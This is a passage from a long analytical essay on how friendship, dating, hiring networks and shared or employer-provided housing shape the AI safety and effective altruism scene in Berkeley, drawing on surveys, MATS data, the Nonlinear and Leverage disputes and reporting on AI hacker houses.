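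Kaufman thought Rockwell's list too strict. In about 15 years of work, he had seen nearly everything on it done in ways he thought reasonable. For instance, two people on a team of about 20 at a technology company realised they liked each other and told their manager. One moved to another team, they started dating, and they were still together about five years later. A commenter called Linch thought that any couple is a risk in an organisation of five, even if neither has power over the other, but that a couple in distant parts of Google hardly matters. Linch would accept a cutoff for exempting large employers anywhere from 20 to 200 staff. Many AI safety nonprofits are near or below the bottom of that range, so the exemption may help the scene less than it helps Google.

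Strict norms can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. Elizabeth, another commenter, had a friend who had done hundreds of hours of unpaid work for EA causes. The friend never got a grant, though worse projects in her field did, because her partner worked at a major grantmaker and she was not very assertive. Wise had warned that a junior partner may not apply, or that the senior partner may be so anxious to avoid favouritism that the junior one gets less than a stranger would.

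After Rockwell's list appeared, Nathan Young polled 59 people on what the norms should be. They broadly agreed that nobody should date a direct report, a funder or a grantee, but they were divided on whether to restrict housing from employers to a short, fixed period; 27% wanted to and 37% did not. Young doubted that the sample was very representative.

### Keeping part of one's life outside the field

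A person can obey all these rules and still find it hard to leave the scene, a drawback that Amber Dawn conceded. A researcher's employer, landlord, partner and best friend may all belong to the scene without authority over one another, so nobody has a conflict of interest. Rules about pairs of people can't help her, because each of her ties is harmless by itself.

The usual advice is to keep some ties outside the scene. *just saying what everyone knows out loud* includes suggestions for people moving to the Bay Area from Chana Messinger, who worked on the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team. She recommended that they stay close to friends and family outside EA, keep track of how much they depend emotionally on new friends, and think about what support they would need if they lost a job, had a bad housemate or went through a break-up. She also told them to separate what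 they had heard from what they had thought through, because people in the Bay seem so smart that it is easy to believe them.

Brennan gave firmer advice in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), recommending that people have several social groups, including friends who aren't rationalists, and keep work, housing and therapy separate. Brennan, a rationalist, had interviewed ten people connected with troubled groups. Researchers at one of these groups, Leverage Research, lived together to save money and mostly dated and socialised with one another. The organisation provided meals and transport and handled their post. By Brennan's account, many lost touch with the outside world, and some found themselves helpless in it after they left.

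Leverage is an extreme case, and most of Brennan's interviewees blamed the troubled groups' beliefs more than their isolation. Brennan also describes Benton House, an early rationalist group house, where one depressed and unemployed young man learned to program and recovered his confidence. Groups tended to do well if they worked on practical projects and badly if they spent hours analysing one another's minds. So living together doesn't ruin a group by itself, but if a group does go wrong, a member with a job and friends elsewhere can find out sooner and leave more easily.

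The strictest proposal is that people who work in the field shouldn't date within it. After a bad break-up, an accountant can move to another firm where nobody knows the story, but AI safety has far fewer employers and funders, so the whole field is a bit like one office. The comparison is partly right in Berkeley, but a ban would also prevent many relationships that don't affect anyone's work. Not everyone can maintain a second community, particularly people who are shy or have a new baby. A few outside friends and some savings would provide much of the same protection with fewer restrictions.

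Employers can help limit overlapping ties by hiring people from outside the social circle. RachelB, a reader of Amber Dawn, stayed away from in-person EA because she found its norms off-putting. She expected them to deter monogamous mid- and late-career professionals, whose experience might have improved how the movement handled risk. Another reader thought newcomers of any kind help break up old loyalties. Amber Dawn favoured hiding applicants' identities during hiring and using recruitment agencies, whose staff would be less tempted to choose a friend.

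Organisers can also keep work and romance to separate events. Peter Wildeford, who says he has a reputation for opposing mixing the two, thinks it is beautiful when EAs date each other but objects to people asking each other out at professional events. He welcomed a rule against using the networking app for dating at EA Global, the movement's main conference series, and would like separate, clearly labelled dating events. An outsider could then take a full part in the professional side without joining the social one.

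People can limit overlapping ties without leaving a hub. Someone who works at Constellation and lives with a nurse and a teacher can still talk informally with colleagues at work. Some EAs who moved away altogether have felt the drawbacks of separation. In July 2026, a commenter on *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas* described returning to Melbourne after four years in London and six months in Oxford. He suspected that his impact had dropped a lot, despite attending conferences once or twice a year, because he missed the deeper connections and watercooler conversations.

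### Secrecy and polyamory

Rules can lead couples to hide their relationships. If a couple expect one of them to lose a job after disclosure, they have a good reason to keep quiet, and a secret relationship is worse for their colleagues than an open one because nobody knows that recusal is needed. This is an argument for mild consequences and private disclosure. Kaufman thought most job applicants would refuse to have their relationships published, but internal disclosure is common in ordinary organisations. If disclosure leads only to a new manager, most couples can be honest without losing much. In Lewars's five-person organisation it may lead to someone's departure, so the temptation to hide a relationship is strongest in small organisations like this one, where secrecy also does the most damage.

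Another worry is that talk of limits is really aimed at polyamorous people, a minority in most places. Amber Dawn had her own polyamorous relationships in mind when she wrote about members' need to feel secure. Limits by role don't need to mention polyamory, since a manager with one partner and a manager with three can both follow a rule against dating subordinates. But the burden can still be unequal. If everyone in a network has three partners, a rule about partners covers three people for each member, and extending it to partners' partners can add six more, while the extension adds no one for a monogamous person.

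Rockwell's advice against dating a funder's partner therefore applies almost entirely to polyamorous people. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, called the advice micromanagement. Linch argued that the duty belongs to the grantmaker, and that someone who goes on a date with a grantmaker hasn't agreed to let the community restrict their other relationships. Rockwell accepted that employers would struggle to enforce such a rule, and suggested that a grantmaker could ask a colleague to review the application. This is better than her original advice because it protects other applicants without telling anyone whom to date.

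### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Much of the remaining disagreement is factual. Nobody knows whether one in ten shared houses and office romances goes badly wrong or one in a hundred, or how much good the others do. Supporters of mild limits assume that recusal works, but it may achieve little if the colleague who takes over the decision is a friend of the couple. Amber Dawn asked whether EAs hire their friends, or whether colleagues become friends and then move in together. The group houses would look the same either way, but only hiring friends would keep out better candidates.

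The sides also guess differently about what people want and how they would act under other arrangements. One commenter proposed asking women whether they would prefer a professional network free of unwanted advances or one in which they could date other EAs, and suspected that more would choose the first. It is also unclear how much useful conversation a Berkeley researcher would lose by living with people from other fields, or how many people now keep their doubts about a project to themselves because the person running it is also their friend, housemate or funder.

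## Whether friendship decides who gets in

Employers keep their hiring records private, so outsiders can't count how often AI safety organisations hire friends of their staff. Interviews, surveys and data from one large fellowship suggest that personal contacts matter a great deal, especially for jobs outside research, but that the contacts who help are often former colleagues or acquaintances rather than close friends.

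### From an invitation to a job

Contacts can decide who gets a job even if nobody sets out to favour a friend. Someone invites a newcomer to a retreat or party, and the newcomer has a good conversation with a researcher, who later recommends them to a colleague who needs help. The colleague offers a short trial, or a funder offers a small grant, and a job follows if the work goes well. By then the employer has seen the newcomer work and can reasonably prefer them to a stranger. But someone who wasn't at the event may never learn that there was an opening.

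In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Asya collected several career stories like this. She works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds programmes to bring people into the field. In one story, Max was a college student when a contact connected him with the organisers of a small Bay Area retreat in 2022. Someone he talked to there offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood Research's machine-learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to spend three days in the Bay Area but stayed for six weeks. The bootcamp led to an internship, and by the time he graduated, someone he had got to know as an intern had offered him a job. Max had to do well at each stage, but an equally able student who missed the retreat would not have had the chance to.

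Small advantages at each step of hiring multiply. Suppose ten jobs open in a year. A friend of the staff hears of eight, while a stranger hears of four. If a recommendation raises the friend's chance of a work trial for each job from 10% to 20%, the friend can expect 1.6 trials and the stranger 0.4. That is a fourfold difference, even though no employer has marked down the stranger's work.

Hosts can leave people out without meaning to. One Berkeley rationalist explained that a host is more likely to forget the hundredth person they would think of than the tenth, and that a recent acquaintance can displace someone the host hasn't talked to for a while. Research collaborations can also depend on who meets in person. Constellation advertises that some papers exist only because their authors met in its building, which puts people without a desk there at a disadvantage.

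### What people told a visitor to Berkeley

In February 2023 a visitor came to Berkeley to look into a friend's remark about "corrupting forces" in the Bay Area. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about 30. Most had some involvement in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The visitor turned the experiences of about ten people into short anonymous accounts, mostly under Shakespearean names, and asked the speakers to correct them. The accounts came out months later, each with a note on whether the speaker still agreed with it.

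The visitor picked some accounts because they seemed typical and others because they were surprising, and filled some gaps with guesses that the speakers could reject. Some speakers checked their accounts much more thoroughly than others. The accounts are therefore good evidence that people in Berkeley had these experiences, but not of how common the experiences were.

In "The Seeker's Game", a man called Valentine runs into Rosaline, an established professional, who invites him to an after-hours office party of a kind he hadn't known existed. Several prominent alignment researchers there tell him things that may help his own research. Afterwards he compares meeting Rosaline to a computer game in which talking to one character unlocks the next event, and wonders whether he should talk to people like her more often. Valentine stood by this account when it came out. Rosaline wasn't his friend,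 and he would probably never have heard of the party if they hadn't met by chance.

Brutus, a young alignment researcher, had plenty of friends in the scene but competed with them for the same limited opportunities. He had become sensitive about parties he wasn't invited to, and feared that people who kept gaining prestige would get too far ahead for him to catch up. His worry makes sense if people also find mentors at parties.

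Newcomers who got in were not always able to learn from the experts around them. Hamlet, another young researcher, had come to Berkeley for mentors and collaborators, but he avoided asking the basic questions he most needed answered because he feared that people who considered him stupid would ignore him. By the time his account appeared, he agreed with it less strongly.

Richard couldn't tell how much to believe the reasons people gave for their career decisions, because they offered arguments about the work and seemed to play down social motives. If he was right, surveys that ask people what shaped their careers will underestimate the influence of friends.

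The notes on agreement are most useful for the harshest story, in which Ulysses overheard a high-status community member at a party casually discussing tricks for gaining influence. He later said he didn't consider the incident representative of EA in Berkeley. Other speakers in the set described opinions they kept to themselves.

A reader of the accounts, who had worked in the Bay Area for up to about six weeks at a time, recalled that more than a quarter of the guests at almost every social event came from the reader's office. The reader had not found this while doing related work in Boston, Oxford or Washington.

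*You can't join the secret inner circle of cool effective altruists* describes many circles rather than a single inner circle. It says that several of them dislike one another, and that the leaders of Pause AI, a protest group, don't go to Anthropic house parties. Groups with high-status members also include plenty of ordinary people. If one group ignores a newcomer, they can therefore try another, although this is little help to someone who wants a particular mentor.

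### Why employers ask people they trust

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The strongest point in a candidate's favour was having worked with the employer before, or having a strong endorsement from a colleague the employer trusted. Employers learned more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

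The reason is a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors properly, so a bad hire uses up time that the organisation can't replace. MATS has an interest in this finding, since its fellowship supplies the kind of reference that employers want, but the explanation is convincing. A mentor who has watched someone do research for three months knows things that an application can't show. A housemate may know that the person is honest and pleasant to be around, which is useful but is much weaker evidence about their research. Because mentors and housemates are sometimes the same people, an employer may struggle to tell which kind of knowledge a recommendation is based on.

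Contacts seem to matter even more for operations and management jobs. In 2026 two career changers published findings from seven interviews and one written reply from people at AI safety organisations. Four named a personal connection as the most common way of hiring, and all but one of the others implied it. Open hiring rounds had often brought in few applicants, or applicants who didn't know the field. AI writing tools had given employers another reason to rely on people they knew, because a polished application no longer showed that the applicant was interested or could think clearly.

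The interviewers were trying to enter the field themselves. Most of the organisations worked on governance or on recruiting and training people, so technical research groups may differ. One leader of a small research organisation, who had just filled an operations job through a referral, didn't think there was a shortage. Referrals can seem adequate to an employer whose friends know good candidates. Most employers also used a practical work test for operations roles, so a stranger who reaches that stage has a fair chance to do well.

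MATS (2026) analysed its own application data from five cohorts, a rare check on whether trusted references identify better people. The data included about 2,200 applicants for the summer 2026 fellowship, about 120 of whom received offers. References from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other type of reference. They predicted mentors' later ratings of the fellows only modestly, and most of that relationship disappeared once the analysis controlled for other parts of the application. A reference from a well-placed referee may therefore help an applicant get in more than it helps predict how good their work will be.

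This comparison has a weakness, since mentors rate only the people MATS admits. If references helped to keep out weak applicants, the ratings would not show it. The same caution applies to a coding test that predicted admission in three cohorts but not performance. Applications were generally poor predictors of mentors' ratings, with everything in them combined explaining between 8% and 34% of the variation, depending on the cohort. Employers have good reason to want more information than a form provides, but the data offer little evidence that a reference from the right organisation provides it.

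### The LinkedIn experiment on weak ties

In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances can be more useful than close friends for finding work. Close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news, whereas an acquaintance moves in different circles. The idea is hard to test because people who want a new job also make new contacts, and sociable people may be better at both making contacts and finding work.

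LinkedIn got around this by changing whom it suggested members connect with. In experiments in 2015 and 2019, it randomly assigned more than 20 million people to different versions of its "People You May Know" feature. Some versions led members to form more weak ties, and others fewer. The members made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. The researchers counted a job as passing along a tie if, at least a year before someone joined a company, their contact had reported working there and the two were already connected.

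One measure of a tie's strength was the number of contacts two people shared, divided by the number of other people at least one of them knew. If two people have 100 connections each, including each other, and share 10 contacts, they know 188 other people between them, and the strength of their tie is 10/188, or about 5%. If they share 70, as two housemates in the same field might, they know only 128 other people between them, and the strength is 70/128, or about 55%.

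In the raw data, strong ties appeared to lead to more jobs, as earlier studies had found. The randomised comparison showed the opposite. The chance that a new tie would lead to a job rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten, then fell. Ties between people who messaged each other least often helped most. In industries that rely heavily on software or are well suited to AI, weak ties led to more job applications than strong ones, while strong ties did better in less digital industries.

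A Berkeley researcher whose friends all know one another probably shares far more than ten contacts with each of them, so another housemate from AI safety would mostly mention jobs the researcher has already heard about. For someone outside the scene, a tie to almost anyone inside it is valuable, as Valentine's tie to Rosaline was. It doesn't have to be a close friendship, but outsiders are less likely to meet insiders who spend their evenings with one another.

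The experiment is a limited guide to Berkeley because it studied new LinkedIn connections, not housemates or old friends. The researchers could see that someone had joined a contact's company but not whether the contact had helped, and they did not measure whether the employer chose the best applicant. Hearing about a job is also different from being recommended for it. A distant acquaintance can forward an advertisement, but the employers whom MATS interviewed wanted to hear from someone who had seen the candidate work, so an outsider may need both kinds of contact to get a job.

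Weak ties take little effort to create. *Learnings from a viral LinkedIn post* reports that on 22 May 2026 a former Google employee posted an appeal on LinkedIn to people who had been laid off, and received 27 calls within 24 hours.

### Ways in that don't require a friend

Many people enter AI safety through open competitions. MATS requires no previous experience in the field, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. For its autumn 2026 fellowship, MATS (2026) said it was looking for people whom traditional routes might overlook, and estimated that applying would take one or two hours. It paid $5,000 a month and provided housing, meals and travel, so fellows didn't need savings or a friend to stay with. It preferred fellows to come to Berkeley or London but would consider letting exceptional candidates work remotely. MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work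 in the field.

MATS has also made its selection less dependent on individual mentors. Each research group used to review its own applicants, but in summer 2026 a central process narrowed the applicant pool before mentors ranked the people who had applied to them. Reviewers worked partly blind, without seeing everything about an applicant, according to MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026).

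A long record of AI safety courses and programmes made little difference to whether mentors ranked an applicant that summer. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026) compared applicants whom mentors ranked with those they didn't. In a random pair of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked one had listed more kinds of AI safety experience about 52.5% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. This is good evidence against the idea that applicants must first collect the scene's credentials.

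Agreement with the field's thinking mattered more. MATS asked applicants to order a set of AI risks and scored how closely their answers matched a reference ranking. Mentors ranked 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth of applicants but only 3.8% of the bottom fifth. A high score may show that someone understands the subject, and anyone can learn the arguments from public writing. But the question could also disadvantage thoughtful dissenters, which would keep the scene insular in its ideas even if it admitted strangers.

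The MATS acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. At that rate, even modest help from a friend who knows what reviewers like can matter. But the open programmes are large. In April 2026 a fieldbuilder, someone who recruits and trains people for AI safety, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships that year. Even if many leave afterwards, a few hundred friends in Berkeley can't know them all.

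Public programmes also rank high in surveys of what influenced people's careers. In 2023 Asya's team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. University groups came first, with 25%, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours with 20%, EA conferences with 12% and Yudkowsky's writing with 11%. The team left out people who had tried to enter and given up, asked about influences rather than how people were hired, and was partly checking the effects of its own grants. University groups and friendship also overlap. Adam, another person in Asya's collection, made most of his close friends in Harvard's group.

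In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 people running leading organisations suggested how applicants could prepare. They most often mentioned courses from BlueDot, which offers introductions to AI safety, followed by the Talos Fellowship and MATS. These suggestions are consistent with the leaders' reliance on references, because a course or fellowship is what a leader would recommend to a stranger, and it may be where the stranger meets their first referee.

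Many jobs are also advertised publicly. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* counts the AI safety and security posts on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. Advertising a job lets outsiders apply, although the employer may still choose someone they know. The analysis also notes that important knowledge about hiring needs is often unwritten, and that fieldbuilders share it when they run into each other at EA conferences. An outsider can therefore find a vacancy without learning what the employer wants.

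### Experienced people from other fields

Open routes seem to work less well for people in mid-career. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, the 2026 sequel to the career changers' first set of interviews, draws on 25 more, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager elsewhere regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to go further, and an employer with that many plausible applicants it doesn't know needs some way to choose among them.

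Five people involved in hiring described questions about values that really tested how well candidates knew the community, including which events and programmes they had attended and whether they used its vocabulary. A civil servant with 20 years' experience could care deeply about AI risk and still fail such a test, while a recent graduate with friends in the community would know what to say. One applicant complained of "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Another went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of these applicants had come forward after reading the first article about the problem, so people with bad experiences were probably overrepresented.

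Employers do have a case for preferring insiders. Some interviewees in the first set thought that a research manager without knowledge of the field would struggle. Others thought that an experienced manager could learn enough in weeks, whereas good professional judgement takes years to develop. They cited a senior professional who arrived with no AI safety background, learned the context in weeks and greatly improved the organisation's efficiency. One success doesn't settle the disagreement, but it suggests that some employers overestimate how long unfamiliarity with the field remains a problem.

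Hiring from a familiar circle may also keep out people who would notice its faults. A participant in the 2026 Generator Residency expected recruits from a good law firm or newsroom to spot weak management, unreliable follow-through, and inward-looking habits that someone who entered the field at 19 might miss. Several residents that summer had already been surprised that senior people they worked with set unclear expectations and dropped tasks. A reader of *AI safety is maturing*, the career changers' first article, complained more harshly about the field's tribalism and asked why they had interviewed only people inside it instead of learning how established industries had solved their hiring problems.

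Friendship is only one cause of this insularity. In *AI safety's Berkeley bubble*, a pseudonymous critic called Mr. Counsel blames the choice of city, which he thinks filters out conservatives, free-market liberals and parents with something to lose. He cites an online discussion about where to put a headquarters, in which people considered mosquitoes and walkability but almost nobody asked whom they would never meet there. His evidence is mostly that discussion and his own impressions, and he admits there are exceptions. But if he is right, a fair hiring process in Berkeley would still have a narrow range of applicants.

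Some of the proposed remedies would make trusted references easier to earn. The employers MATS interviewed liked the idea of a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering traits such as independence and speed. Some also wanted four-week work trials, which could test four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship but would produce less research. One of the experienced applicants suggested learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. Its candidates took a single national assessment, and those who passed could apply to any federal agency and spend two paid years finding out whether the work suited them.

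## When the home is also the workplace

People who find a job in the scene often find a room through the same contacts. The room may come from a group of friends, an employer, a fellowship programme or a company that rents to people who want contacts in AI. When something goes wrong, the consequences depend a lot on who can take the room away and what else they control.

Housemates who work together can't get away from a conflict at work by going home, as colleagues normally can. If one is also the other's boss or funder, the junior one has to be careful at home as well as at work. Julia Wise observed that lunch with senior people can feel like a job interview, and living with them can create many more situations like that.

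Working hours also become harder to define. According to Asterisk, many Bay Area group houses organise themselves like start-ups, with Slack channels, compulsory meetings and sometimes chore quotas with points and leaderboards. At ten at night, a resident may get a question about research and a reminder about the bins on the same app. Parties in these houses can help a guest's career, but there is no personnel department. A guest with a complaint about another guest can only tell the hosts, who may be that person's friends or business partners.

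Losing a job is harder when it also means losing a home. Suppose two researchers each receive a package worth $5,000 a month. One gets it all in cash and rents a room for $1,700, while the other gets $3,300 and a $1,700 room in the employer's house. Both have saved $5,100 when they lose their jobs. The renter can stay for three months while looking for work. The other has to move at once and find a landlord who will accept a tenant with no income. If that landlord wants a month's rent as a deposit, the second researcher can afford only two months.

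### Friends who share a lease

Friends who rent together have the most equal arrangement, at least if they all signed the lease. If only one person signed and the others sublet, that person is in effect their landlord and may also be their colleague. Some houses have newcomers sublet for up to a few months before the residents vote on whether they can stay. Many jobs in the scene also begin with a trial, so some of the same people could be deciding at once whether a newcomer can keep their room and their job.

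Shared homes save residents money and give them company. Zarinah Agnew, who helps run a collective of more than two dozen shared homes in San Francisco, Berkeley and Oakland, told Asterisk that buying groceries for 12 people is far more efficient than buying for one. Residents also get space they couldn't afford alone. Another organiser said that many people had been lonely before they came to San Francisco and would have found it hard to make friends.

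Friends can also help someone who loses a job. Winter Ku, who helped found a house of six adults and three children, covers rent for housemates who are less financially secure. An employer is less likely to cover rent for someone it has just dismissed. But Ku's house spends a lot of time resolving conflicts, which Ku said took energy away from other parts of life. These houses mostly serve people outside AI safety, so they are examples of what group living can offer but don't indicate how often safety researchers get those benefits.

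### When the employer provides the room

Founders of ordinary AI start-ups also like to keep their staff nearby. *There is no ceiling* (Neely, 2026) describes a recent Stanford graduate who wanted to buy a house in San Francisco and fill it with his small team, and presents this as part of the local start-up playbook. He offered 30% over the asking price in cash but lost his first choice.

The form of a housing benefit affects how much an employee depends on the company. Fortune (2025) reported that Cluely, which makes software for job interviews and work calls, had leased eight apartments for employees a minute's walk from its office. Its chief executive said that going to the office "should feel like you're walking to your living room". Lindy, another start-up, offered staff $1,000 a month towards rent. Someone who leaves Lindy loses the money but can keep a lease in their own name, whereas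 someone who leaves while living in a company apartment may have to move.

### The Nonlinear dispute

The most complete public record of what can go wrong with employer housing among effective altruists concerns Nonlinear, a small organisation that helped people start new projects. Much of what happened took place outside the Bay Area, including in Puerto Rico and the Bahamas. The three founders, a couple and the man's brother, travelled together and moved between rented homes once or twice a month. In 2022 two employees lived and travelled with them.

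The allegations became public in September 2023, when Ben Pace published *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*. Pace had managed Lightcone's office in Berkeley and began asking questions after two of the founders applied to visit it. He spent 100 to 200 hours on the investigation and spoke to the founders for about three hours, but said he had mostly searched for negative information and was not trying to give a balanced picture. He called the two former employees Alice and Chloe.

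Alice and Chloe told Pace that Nonlinear had refused their requests for separate lodging, and that they often knew no locals and had only the founders to talk to. They said they did all the menial housework, including cleaning up food the founders spilled in the kitchen, because the founders considered their own time more valuable. Chloe later wrote that she had to negotiate for lifts to medical errands in Puerto Rico because the group was staying in mountain towns where taxis were hard to find. Alice said that when she was ill with covid, nobody would fetch her vegan food, so she barely ate for two days.

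Nonlinear disputed 85 claims in Pace's post, and that December it published a reply with an appendix of about 200 pages. It said it had bought Alice vegan food and had more in the house. It also said housework was part of Chloe's job as an assistant, and that her own records showed assistant work took only about 10% of her time. According to Nonlinear, Alice had lived and worked elsewhere for two of her four months, and Chloe's boyfriend had stayed with the group for two of her five months while Nonlinear paid for his rent and groceries.

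If Alice lived elsewhere for two months, the claim that staff couldn't live apart from the founders is wrong as a general statement, though Nonlinear could still have refused particular requests. The boyfriend's long stay also counts against the claim that Chloe was completely isolated. But he was living at the employer's expense too, so although Chloe had company, his presence didn't provide her with somewhere else to go.

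The two sides agree more closely about the cash. Chloe received $1,000 a month plus her rent, food and travel. Pace reported a verbal agreement that the whole package would be worth about $75,000 a year. Nonlinear said that Chloe had a written contract. It estimated the package at about $70,000, including about $58,000 for travel and living expenses. One reader thought Nonlinear had refuted the major accusations but still objected to this sum, because an employee can spend a salary on anything, unlike benefits such as plane tickets. The objection is particularly important for someone who may want to leave. If Chloe had saved half of her $1,000 a month, she would have needed more than three months to put aside one month's rent for a private room near downtown Berkeley at 2022 prices.

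Alice's dependence is harder to settle. She told Pace that she had €700 in her account when she quit. Nonlinear replied that she had another account and a business that she had said brought in about $3,000 a month. Nonlinear also questioned her honesty more generally. Several people who doubted Alice's word told Pace that they trusted Chloe's. Pace later said he was investigating the two or three claims in Nonlinear's reply that most contradicted his post, and would correct any mistakes.

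The founders' view of the living arrangement is more useful than most of the disputed details. Before publishing, Pace sent them a summary of their position, which one of them called good. According to the summary, they had wanted employees who were also members of their "family unit", one of the two employees had become more financially dependent on them than they expected, and the experiment had gone poorly enough that they would not repeat it. Kat Woods, one of the founders, also told Pace she had decided not to live with employees again. The founders had reason to defend the arrangement, so their decision to give it up is good evidence that it had serious problems, whoever was to blame for them.

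### Leverage Research in Oakland

Leverage Research studied how people think and tried to make them more effective. Its members lived and worked in shared houses, first in Brooklyn and later in Oakland, until the core project broke up in 2019. The group had close links to the rationalists and effective altruists but was not an AI safety laboratory. Brennan found that some members felt helpless after they left.

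Former members disagree about what Leverage Research was like. In the autumn of 2021, Zoe Curzi published a critical account of her time there, which readers debated in the comments on *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*. Leverage's former head of operations published a long defence that December. Another former member remembered kind, thoughtful people who respected her boundaries, and the best intellectual environment of her life. She said the worst part was the hostility of outsiders, including hate mail from effective altruists and rationalists.

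These accounts can all be honest. The member with good memories described Leverage as large and decentralised, and knew at least two former employees whose experiences had been seriously negative. Someone with savings and outside friends could have enjoyed the same house that a more dependent colleague found suffocating. An employee of the reorganised Leverage, who had not worked there before 2019, answered the critics by denying that the old group had been a "parasitic bad actor". The employee said the group had suffered years of bullying and ridicule, and thought the rationalist community should decide for itself whether any harm had been abnormal.

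Outsiders had trouble judging partly because the group's founder, Geoff Anders, had asked departing members to sign an agreement about sharing information. Curzi wrote that he asked her at least three times and told her everyone else had signed. Another member reportedly refused as well. An agreement like this restricts people more when they have lived where they worked, since they can hardly describe their home life without describing their employer.

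### A free room for posting every day

Some programmes, such as MATS and Constellation's visiting fellowship, give participants free housing for a fixed period. Lighthaven hosted a more unusual free residency in July 2026, when nearly 60 people who make short videos moved in for a month. Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, had advertised the scholarships in April in *Open Thread 431*, which joked about the quarrels that influencers have "when you force them into close proximity".

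Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, named after the bootcamp, reports that participants lived at Lighthaven rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day. Anyone who hadn't posted by 11:59 pm had to leave the house. Participants also received $2,000 each, according to Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow*, a hostile column about the application form. Some people online assumed there must be a catch.

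*The Inkhaven Residency*, an earlier programme at Lighthaven, invited people to spend November 2025 learning to blog, and they too had to leave if they missed a daily post. Bloggers with a home nearby could take part without living there. The programme cost $2,000 by itself, $3,500 with a room and $4,700 with a room and meals, so a month's housing was worth about $1,500. At that rate, someone expelled from the video bootcamp on 10 July would have lost about $1,000 worth of accommodation. For a visitor such as the 19-year-old law student from Chile whom Transformer's reporter met, finding a bed that night might have been a bigger problem than losing the money.

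The deadline was harsh but clear. Everyone knew the rule in advance, a 15-second video takes little work, and nobody had to guess whether a host was displeased with them. Organisers who can end someone's residency whenever they lose confidence in that person have far more power, even if they never mention it.

The organisers worried that participants hoping for a career in AI safety would feel a subtler pressure to make videos that agreed with their hosts. MIRI paid for part of the bootcamp and employed one of the organisers, and its founder, Yudkowsky, visited the participants. Ronny Fernandez, who helped create the programme, said that anyone who doesn't try hard to avoid running an "indoctrination camp" will end up running one by accident. He and his colleagues repeatedly told participants that they didn't have to post about AI.

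Many participants loved living there. One, Wyn, said every night was a sleepover and nobody wanted to go to bed. Another, Camden, pointed out that many of them would never otherwise have met. But organisers may not know everything that happens at a party in a residence. One Saturday, guests tried unpleasant experiences for fun, and some queued to be waterboarded by people who were not part of the programme. Everyone had volunteered and no one was hurt. Fernandez said the organisers found out only afterwards, so a participant who objected at the time would have had nobody in charge to turn to, and could not have gone home to get away from the party because they lived there.

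### Commercial hacker houses

Hacker houses market their rooms largely on the people a resident will meet. In September 2026 the New York Times published an investigation of these houses, based on police and court files and interviews with over 20 people who work in AI. Business Standard ran a shortened version, *The AI party house where Silicon Valley networking has a dark side*. The Times identified at least ten such houses in the Bay Area. A room can cost $10,000 a month, nearly six times the price of a private room near downtown Berkeley in 2022. Some houses have waiting lists of more than 40 people for each room.

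The best known is AGI House, an eight-bedroom mansion in Hillsborough, south of San Francisco. Police have recorded 37 incidents there since 2022, at least 17 of them involving complaints about large parties and events. In 2025 they also received at least four requests to check on someone's welfare. More serious records include a woman's report that a resident pressured her for sex and that she climbed over a gate to get away. Xataka's *Hay una mansión en Silicon Valley* points out that these are complaints and police visits, not convictions. The total of 37 is also weak evidence of how dangerous the house is, because nobody has compared it with other venues that hold as many parties.

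AGI House and another mansion about three kilometres away both annoyed their neighbours. The second mansion operated from 2021 to 2024, and police visited it at least 20 times, mostly about noise. Its owner later claimed $200,000 for damage that included a rodent infestation.

These houses serve the wider AI industry. Their residents are often start-up founders or engineers at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some may care about safety, but the investigation did not single out safety workers, so its findings are not evidence that homes in the AI safety scene have the same problems. They do show what can happen when a landlord's business depends on filling a house with useful strangers.

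Business can take over the living space. At AGI House, Weiss, a reporter for The Free Press, found a grand dining room filled with rows of cheap tables and dozens of chairs. One of the original residents told her that the house was starting to help build companies. Rocky Yu, a venture capitalist, has managed the house since 2023, and it is connected to a venture capital fund. A resident with a start-up may therefore be paying rent to a potential investor, and so have good reason not to complain about the noise. Yu has said in court documents that he tried to curb the partying.

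Residents can't always be sure who is in charge, either. Tech Times UK's *Woman Climbed Gate to Escape Notorious AI Hacker House* (2026) reports that Jeremy Nixon, a former Google researcher, opened AGI House in 2022 under the name NeoGenesis. By the end of 2025 the founder and the manager were suing each other. Daily Journal's *Entrepreneur says manager stole AI mansion, denying he abandoned it* (2025) reports that the founder accused the manager of seizing the house and freezing him out, while the manager said the founder had abandoned it.

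An operator who is clearly in charge can at least act quickly. A former resident of Launch House, a founders' residence in Beverly Hills, said in Free Press Journal's *Silicon Valley's Secret 'Whisper Network'* that its founders removed a man at once and changed the locks after several women complained together about his behaviour. At Genesis, a San Francisco hacker house that Nixon had co-founded, Yehong Zhu accused a resident of rape. She says an organiser suggested forming a committee and voting on whether he should leave. A vote is a poor way to judge a serious accusation when the voters are friends of the accused or have invested money with him.

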